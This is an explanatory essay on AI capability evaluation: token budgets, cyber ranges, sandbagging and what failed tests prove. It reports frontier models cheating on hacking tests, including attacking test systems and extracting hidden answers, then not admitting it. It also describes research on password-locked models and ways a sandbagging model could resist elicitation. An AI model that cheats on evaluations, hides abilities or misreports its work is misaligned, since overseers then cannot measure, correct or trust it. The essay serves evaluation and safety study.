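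A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also offers a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Token use seems to rise faster under this rule than under the formula, so neither is precise enough to set a budget by. The data cover only tasks that some agent solved, so they indicate how many tokens a successful attempt is likely to need, but a model with that many tokens may still fail.

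A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which distorts a popular measure called the time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the collection took 12 hours as of May 2026. Unless AISI added longer tasks after that, the 14-hour estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks the models were tested on.

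The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. In *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, The Decoder reads AISI's chart as showing that, among models released over the previous year, the time horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with the small budget and every 40 to 50 days with the large one.

AISI knows that a limit of 2.5 million tokens is too low to show what the best models can do, but it keeps that limit for its long-running trend so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without a limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon from the tasks it had in May.

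### When more tokens don't help

On HealthBench, where a second AI model grades answers against criteria written by physicians, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. But they did much better when McFadyen and colleagues let them submit more than one answer, so a tester who took the plateau as the limit of their medical ability would have underestimated them. An answer counted as a success if it scored above the median. Letting a model revise and resubmit its answer raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the same total budget among ten fresh attempts, and counting a success if any of them succeeded, raised it from 50% to 78%.

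These figures credit the model with its best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one, which happened most often on HealthBench. A user without the grading criteria might not know which answer to keep, so the higher figure may overstate how useful the model is to them. It is still the more relevant measure of what the model can produce.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Further submissions added about 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and about nine when it was not. Whether a tester should provide that feedback depends on what a real user could check. A user can run an exploit to see whether it works, but often can't check the answer to an open-ended expert question.

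Splitting a token budget into several fresh attempts sometimes works worse than spending it on one long attempt. On FrontierMath, the three newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse when the budget was split ten ways. A tester who divides a fixed budget into many short attempts may therefore underestimate the newest models in particular.

How an unsuccessful attempt ended can also help evaluators decide what to try next. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the software stopped at least 92% of unsolved attempts because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens alone would probably not have helped those attempts, but a different prompt or scaffold might have. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsolved attempts ran out of tokens, so the obvious next step for those is a larger token budget.

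McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. Even the flat curves are evidence of a plateau only with that scaffold.

### Was the model weaker, or the attempt?

When a new model succeeds where an older one failed, the older model may have lacked the ability, or its testers may have failed to bring it out. Bronchain and Standaert's attack on ANSSI's protected AES also worked on ANSSI's own measurements, which left little doubt that its success came from the attack method. AI testers often change the model and the method at the same time, which makes it harder to tell which change led to the success.

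The clearest example of a weak attempt involves OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Six of AISI's hacking tasks take experts at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, but it solved the sixth on every attempt only when AISI removed the limit. The model was the same, so the token limit caused its earlier failures on that task.

#### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

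AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 with the same budget and number of attempts. Since the budget was equal, this difference is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was the weaker model, at least with AISI's scaffold.

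But the token budget mattered too. No model that AISI tested has completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped at 10 million, Mythos Preview, like all the others, would have failed to finish.

The curves help separate the two explanations. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on this range. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped making progress well before 100 million tokens, so it more likely failed for lack of ability than for lack of tokens. Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models were still improving when their tokens ran out. With a larger budget, they might have finished or got stuck a few steps later.

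Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned at the time that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. By May, AISI had a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

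The improvement suggests that further training made the model stronger, but the sample is small. If the earlier version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower and both versions were equally able, there would still be about an 11% chance that three successes in 20 attempts all came from the newer version.

#### Zero Energy

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the older model's failure.

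Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

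According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Thesis9 also describes a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The extra access made the range easier, but it would not explain the difference between the models if all three had it equally.

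Tests by another laboratory, Irregular, also point to a real difference in ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests that use real software and hardware. Astra had a higher success rate than Sol on easy challenges (63% against 14%), medium ones (30% against 15%) and hard ones (39% against 17%). Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. On a separate test of complete attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for Sol.

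In these results, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, although we would expect it to if only its ability limited it. Something else may have held it back on both, but a small number of challenges could also produce this pattern by chance.

The published results mostly suggest that the older models were weaker. Newer models did better than older ones with the same budget on The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by two separate organisations. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks they compared across generations. But the results don't show that the older models had reached their limits. To find out, testers would have to go back to a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol and try it on Zero Energy with larger budgets and other prompts and scaffolds.

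### Scores that are too high

A test can also overstate a model's ability. Someone who extracts the right key from a chip has shown that the chip leaks, but an AI model may get the right answer by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the software that runs the test.

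Every model that AISI checked attempted to cheat in some of its hacking tests without being prompted to. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts whether or not they worked, and they are lower limits because the automated monitor may have missed some.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people read the records of its published tests, and as far as it knows, undetected cheating has not raised the scores it reports.

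In one case, a configuration error made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. If the model had given up instead, its failure would have shown nothing about its ability, because no model could have solved the task. When a model fails, testers should also check that the task can be solved.

Cheating can also make it impossible to settle on a score. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may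 understate its ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly.

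## Testing elicitation methods on models with known hidden abilities

Nobody knows how well GPT-5.6 Sol could have done on Zero Energy with a better attempt, so we can't measure how much AISI's attempt missed. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model to have an ability it doesn't normally show. They know the ability is there, much as a side-channel evaluator knows the key when profiling, so they can count how often an elicitation method fails to find it.

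If a method fails on three of 20 such models, its estimated miss rate is 15%. Many methods recover only part of an ability, however. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure this with

recovery = (score after elicitation − score while hidden) / (full score − score while hidden)

Suppose a model scores 30% when its ability is hidden and 70% when it isn't. A method that raises the score from 30% to 60% closes three quarters of that gap, so its recovery is 0.75. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 65%, the model would still have tested below the threshold with this method, even though its full ability is above it.

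Researchers need many models to show that an elicitation method has a low miss rate. Ten successes in ten independent trials only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 26%. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 successes in 59 trials.

### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary in a translation test. An ability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a prompt that works.

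Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The main tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

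Fine-tuning on good worked examples was very effective. On tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise. On the code explanations, fine-tuning never reached the score the model achieved with the password, probably because the model could not imitate those examples well. Fine-tuning on examples from the strong model itself came very close to the full score on every task, but a tester would not normally have such examples.

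Examples from Llama 7B, a less able model, worked less well. Locked models given these examples did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. The problem grows as models improve, because testers may have no good examples of a task that a model does better than any person.

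If testers can recognise a right answer but can't produce one, they can use reinforcement learning, which has the model make many attempts and reinforces the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks if the visible performance was good enough to start from. In mathematics, the locked model produced correct solutions so rarely that the training had little to reinforce. A model that gave only random output did not improve at all.

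Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from a subject where the model had no hidden ability had little effect.

### Harder locks and combined methods

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared elicitation methods on password-locked and circuit-broken models. One method, activation steering, changes the signals inside a model while it runs. According to Tan and colleagues, it largely failed on the circuit-broken models.

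Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues later tried several methods on the same two kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). They used base and "instruct" versions of Mistral models. The instruct version has had extra training in following instructions. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model got right.

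| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
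| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. It compares how a model's attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different places in the text, work together when the model tries its best and when it underperforms. It then trains small adjustments to the heads that differ most between the two cases.

No method was best on all four models. Worked examples in the prompt did well on both locked models, but the circuit-broken base model scored 27% with them, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When the first words of the model's answer were written for it, the same model scored 61%. A tester who had tried only worked examples could easily have concluded that the model lacked knowledge of the subject.

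Fine-tuning did much worse on the locked models here than in 2024. The number of examples may explain this, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues report one comparison with only four and sixteen examples. The results also varied between runs. When they told Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned all its weights, its MMLU score averaged 64% over five runs, with a spread of 19 points either way. A tester who trains a model only once may get a bad run and mistake it for a lack of ability.

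Combining methods sometimes raised scores substantially. Llama 3.3 70B, also instructed to underperform, scored 20% on MMLU with worked examples in the prompt, and 47% when Niyigaba and colleagues also switched off selected attention heads. With Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, worked examples alone reduced the score from 24% to 16%, and switching off heads as well recovered only part of that loss. On the locked and circuit-broken models in the table, switching off heads added less than 1.5 points to the score from either prompting method.

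Tan and colleagues compared four ways of hiding an ability in three smaller models: prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit-breaking. Changing one internal signal at one layer of the network restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs on the first three kinds of model, and the median recovery was 96%. The same method failed on the circuit-broken models. The miss rate would have been about 15% if they had built only the first three kinds, and close to 100% if they had built only circuit-broken models. A miss rate therefore depends on both the elicitation method and how the ability was hidden.

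A second method also restored full performance on the circuit-broken models. But Tan and colleagues used inside knowledge for both methods. For the first, they recorded each model on 40 questions with the ability hidden and with it showing. The second reused the model's stored response to a password, although the password's exact wording mattered surprisingly little. A tester who suspects an unfamiliar model is underperforming has no recording of its best behaviour to compare with.

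### Changing the weights to predict what prompts might find

There are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) conclude that the worst behaviour a tester finds with prompts is a lower limit on the worst that prompts could produce. They suggest borrowing a principle from engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load. Testers would attack a model's weights or internal signals, even if real users could only type prompts, and use the result as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might do.

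To test this idea, Che and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, made 65 models by applying eight training methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five with prompts and six by tampering with the weights or internal signals.

The original model answered 70% of the hazardous-biology questions correctly, and the most successful removal method cut this to 26%. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Testing with prompt attacks alone could therefore have suggested that the knowledge was gone. One removal method kept the score at or below 36% under every attack, but the resulting models had difficulty writing fluently.

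The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI also supplied a private prompt attack that the authors outside the institute had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the models. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate in most cases, but not an upper limit. On the original model, the best prompt attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack scored 71%.

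These counts are weaker evidence than 65 separate tests would be, because all the models came from the same original and 64 were snapshots taken at eight points during each of the eight training methods. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not independent and that other models may behave differently.

The attacks also overlapped a lot, with three underlying patterns accounting for 89% of the variation in how much the 11 attacks raised the scores. Several failed attacks of similar kinds are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of failed attacks of different kinds. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only moderately. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

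Some of the training texts were biology papers, so fine-tuning might have taught the models biology instead of uncovering what they already knew. But the recovery was probably too fast for this to be the full explanation. For every removal method that left the model useful, at most 16 training steps and 128 examples restored more than 30 percentage points. A single step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

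Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack reliably predicted success with the other.

### The sandbagging auditing game

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. A tester with an unfamiliar model also has to decide what a rise in score means. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at AISI that tested this. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities in some tests. Another team had 160 hours of working time to identify which ones, and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal signals. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models.

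The percentages below are the second team's estimates of the chance that each model had a hidden ability. They are probably exaggerated, because the rules required extreme estimates to win.

| Model | What it really was | First estimate | Estimate after fine-tuning was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid abilities in many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability in hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
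| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The testers judged one of the five models correctly at first and two in the end, while coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average. In each phase they caught one of the two models that were hiding something. They raised false alarms on all three harmless models at first and on two of them later. In their first report they called Cedar, the hiding model they had missed, "the only model that should be deployed".

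These figures are too small to give a miss rate. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the testers caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. One catch in two attempts is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and Bloom, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, say that ten models, including five from that trial, and a single team of testers are too few for an estimate.

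Some of the errors came from the testers' expectations about model size. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the first team had padded to look larger. The testers had the ordinary version as a trusted reference, but still found Yew's mistakes suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better. Prompting also misled them, because even irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, sometimes improved harmless models as much as they improved Cedar, or more.

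#### What fine-tuning added

The testers caught Cedar underperforming because its scores rose sharply after they trained it on a single worked example. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training Oak on other tasks had no such effect, because it was not underperforming on them. Greenblatt and colleagues had found the same for subjects in which a model was hiding nothing.

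Taylor and colleagues also tried training the models not to refuse requests. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden abilities this way, but here it raised no scores.

Training on one example from the right test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some harmless ones. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained as much on a set of reasoning tasks. Oak's gain was also misleading, because it exceeded the 13 points that the password added, so the training had done more than remove the underperformance.

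Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune a model on the test task whether or not they suspect it of sandbagging, and use the score it gets afterwards. Developers don't have to work out why the score rose. But for open-ended work such as research, there may be no good examples to train on. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that outside testers don't always have the access needed to train a model.

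#### Detection tests in 2026

A statistical check in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) flags patterns of right and wrong answers that a genuine model would be unlikely to produce. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of 171 genuine models, it caught 28 of 31 runs with targeted underperformance and 29 of 30 with triggered underperformance. It caught only 11 of 31 runs with uniform underperformance, probably because a model that does worse on everything gives answers much like a weaker model's.

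Asking a model whether it sandbags can also err in the other direction, by drawing confessions from models that don't. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 such yes-or-no questions to Cedar, Oak and several ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model from which AISI had made Cedar and Oak, falsely confessed on three of the questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six.

### Does a planted ability resemble a natural one?

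These experiments all use models that people altered on purpose. For naturally hidden abilities, the measured miss rates are too low if those abilities are harder to bring out, and too high if they are easier.

Greenblatt and colleagues think their models may be too easy to unlock. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule for when to perform badly, while a natural failure to show an ability may depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained each model to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to elicit than one that nobody had trained for. The locked models' answers also imitated those of a strong model, though badly, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

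Another worry is that fine-tuning adds only a thin layer of behaviour, which more fine-tuning can easily remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training very small models on a toy task with the password lock present from the start. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later, but still not very many. This suggests that the thin-layer effect is real but too small to explain all of fine-tuning's success.

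Planted behaviour may also be unusually easy to detect in a model's internal activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models trained for narrow purposes. In each family of models, the training left traces in the activations that revealed its purpose, and these traces were stronger than ordinary, more varied training would leave. Methods that examine a model's internals, such as the one Niyigaba and colleagues propose, may therefore do better on planted abilities than on natural ones.

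Unlike a password-locked model, a model that sandbags for its own reasons might plan to resist elicitation. Taylor and colleagues describe two ways it could do this. It might perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training and keep underperforming elsewhere. Or it might avoid good answers so consistently that there were none for reinforcement learning to reward.

In other respects, a real sandbagger might be easier to catch. Cedar had learned directly when to underperform and did not have to work it out during the test. AISI expects that a deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, and testers might be able to read that reasoning. Cedar also may not know that it is underperforming, so there is less for questions and probes aimed at deception to detect. In the trial game, a model trained from explicit instructions to underperform sometimes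 made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the testers caught it.

Taylor and Bloom think the main limitation of many such studies is that the models are not realistic enough. They had a more suitable model, Willow, which probably does represent itself as underperforming, but it was not ready in time for the game.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily others find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours such as excessive flattery or secret political loyalties. An automated investigator found the behaviours more easily in models trained on documents than in models trained on demonstrations. These behaviours were habits rather than abilities, but the result supports testing an elicitation method on several kinds of model with hidden abilities, as Tan and colleagues did.

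One response is to measure how natural a planted model looks. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes training a classifier to distinguish the planted model's written reasoning from the original model's. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier can't tell them apart. A second measure checks whether researchers can detect what was planted from the model's internal signals. A model can pass both checks and still differ from a natural sandbagger, since nobody has a confirmed natural example to compare it with in detail.

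Most documented elicitation failures did not involve a model hiding an ability. GPT-5.5 failed one of AISI's hacking tasks only because its token budget was too small. Testers can't use password-locked models to measure how often a method would miss an ability because the token budget was too small or the model lacked a tool. Greenblatt and colleagues designed these models only to test whether a method finds abilities that some prompt could have brought out.

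## What a failed attempt is worth as evidence

A single success proves that a model has an ability, as long as the model did not cheat. A failure is evidence against the ability only to the extent that a model with the ability would probably have succeeded. If such a model would have passed the test 95 times out of 100, a failure is a good reason to think the ability is missing, but the tester learns very little from a failure if such a model would have failed nine times out of ten.

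A failed attack can be good evidence, as a negative medical test is, but it is not a guarantee, because no number of failed prompts rules out a prompt that nobody has tried. A reply under *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* makes this distinction for AI. It argues that nobody can prove a model will never show an ability under future elicitation techniques, but evaluators can predict a range for the model's abilities and treat the model differently if the 95% upper limit of that range crosses an agreed threshold.

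### How much a failure should change a belief

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 models, of which 100 have a dangerous ability. The test has a miss rate of 5%, so it finds the ability in 95 of the 100 models that have it and misses it in five. The 100 models without the ability all fail. Five of the 105 models that fail, or about 5%, have the ability.

More generally, write π for the probability, before the test, that a model has the ability, and β for the miss rate. If no model without the ability can pass, then

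P(ability, after a failure) = πβ / (πβ + 1 − π)

Here πβ is the probability that the model has the ability and the test misses it, and 1 − π is the probability that the model lacks the ability. The table gives the probability that the model has the ability, given that it failed one test.

| Probability before the test | Miss rate of 5% | Miss rate of 50% | Miss rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 5% | 9% |
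| 50% | 5% | 33% | 47% |
| 90% | 31% | 82% | 89% |

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real model. An evaluator who starts at 50% and uses a test with a 90% miss rate ends at 47% after a failed attempt, so the test was hardly worth running. The result also depends on the starting probability. If there was already good reason to expect the ability, perhaps because similar models have it, even the best test in the table leaves a probability of 31%.

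A failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by β, the test's miss rate. How small β needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a case where releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the odds start out even, the evidence has to lower them by a factor of at least 100. A single test would need a miss rate of 1% or less, so the test that lowers the probability from 50% to 5% would not be good enough.

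The formula also holds only if models without the ability always fail. If they sometimes pass, for example by cheating, a failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. Kaur compares models of elevated risk with models of acceptable risk, again with invented numbers. If a red team (testers who play the attacker) succeeds against 90% of the risky models and 10% of the acceptable ones, a failure lowers the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine. If it also succeeds against 85% of the acceptable ones, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. Interpreting a red team's failure therefore requires knowing its success rate against acceptable models as well as risky ones.

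Evaluators can estimate the miss rate by testing their procedure on models with planted abilities, which Kaur would call positive controls. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build these models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeded on them.

Some evaluators make the same comparison without numbers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked whether a model's failures were more likely if it lacked the ability than if it had it. They gave no point estimates, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged the failures to be moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do the test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the ability in actual use.

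The support for claims about actual use is weaker partly because the test uses a stand-in for the real task. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory and then to pick it from four cities. Someone who can't recall Vientiane may still recognise it in the list. The miss rate therefore has to include the chance that the model fails the stand-in task but could do the real one.

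### What repetition adds

If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* straight failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten failures, the limit is 26%, the same as for a miss rate after ten successes. For a larger number of failures, *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 straight failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

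A low success rate can still be dangerous. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. AISI paid an average of about $10 an attempt for its hacking tasks, so 500 attempts at that price would cost about $5,000. An attacker who can keep trying without getting caught might well pay that.

Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes, Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no cases does not show that the risk is zero.

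A single success may prove less than a run with no successes when the question is how often a model does something rather than whether it can. Kaur compares two models, one that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and one that does so for 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If they produce one, the odds still fall by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate would usually produce about five. If both rates were ten times lower, finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts would lower the odds by less than a quarter, and it would take about 4,600 prompts without a harmful answer to lower them by a factor of ten.

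All these calculations require independent attempts. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the last answer, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second trial would have to start again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Prompts written from the same template aren't fully independent either. If they come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones.

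Repetition can't remove an obstacle that every attempt shares. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. If it does, there is a 20% chance that the tester's scaffold can never bring it out, and otherwise each attempt has a 50% chance of success. One failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 37.5%, and ten failures lower it to about 17%, where it stays even after a thousand. A tester who treated the attempts as independent would have put it at 0.6% after ten failures.

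The upper limit from repeated failures therefore applies only to the procedure that the tester repeated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from hacking in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. More runs with the original set-up would have measured the 5% more precisely but would not have shown that the model could reach 71%.

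Evaluators also need failures to calculate an upper limit, and the best models now produce few. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of METR's tasks. The model could complete tasks of an estimated 12 hours half the time, but the 95% upper limit on that length was 60 hours. The researcher expected that by mid-2027, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

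### When elicitation gives an upper limit

Statistics cover only the procedure that testers used, so testers need a separate argument that no better procedure would matter. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sets out such an argument and its weak points.

An evaluation's upper limit on a model's capability can be wrong because other people get more out of the model than the testers did. To rule this out, the developer has to compare the testers' labour and skill with those of the attackers they stood in for. The developer also has to repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than the earlier test showed, the developer must still be able to respond, which requires keeping the model's weights on secure servers.

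The limit can also be wrong because the model does better in use than in the test, perhaps because it sandbagged the test. More testers may not help, since they might all see the same underperformance. Redwood Research considers two ways to deal with this problem.

#### Prompting a helpful-only model

A developer who relies on prompting a helpful-only model has to defend three premises:

1. The developer has listed the plausible reasons for underperformance.
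2. The helpful-only training has removed most of them.
3. The rest are unlikely to apply.

The list might include sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating people where another approach would work better. A developer has no sure way to check that the list is complete.

The training can remove an aversion to harm fairly easily, because a model with that aversion would probably show it on many tasks, including some in the training. A model that sandbagged only on a few important tests might never sandbag during training, in which case the training would not remove the behavior.

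The developer then has to argue that such selective sandbagging is unlikely. It would help to show that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and that it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones. The last two are weak evidence when the ability being tested is hard to predict. Redwood Research thought in 2025 that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, but a developer has to make that judgement again for each new model.

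#### Fine-tuning on the task

If the developer can't rule out sandbagging, fine-tuning might remove it. This also depends on three premises:

1. A model that would underperform on the test also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises this underperformance.
3. The training removes what it penalises.

The training tasks may be too few or too different from the test tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. A model that sandbags on only one of the test tasks will perform at full ability throughout training, so the training will have no underperformance to correct.

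The training can penalise underperformance only where people can demonstrate or recognise a better answer. People may be able to do this until the model is far better than any person, because they can spend a week producing an example of something the model does in five minutes. But a model may do best with methods that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so training an agent to copy people could make it perform worse.

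Training that penalises underperformance may not remove it. The developer may have too few examples, or the model may underperform so rarely that the penalty has little effect. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models that successfully resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, though fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered their abilities. A model might also be able to learn from experience over a month of use, an ability that the developer's training never exercised and may not be able to bring out.

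Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning should work in many cases because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. A model should need few examples to learn it, much as a few examples can stop a model from refusing. If fine-tuning works on several kinds of model with planted abilities, as this reasoning predicts, Redwood Research would count that as reasonably strong evidence. These experiments can't cover an ability that researchers have no way to bring out, because the researchers wouldn't know what full performance looks like.

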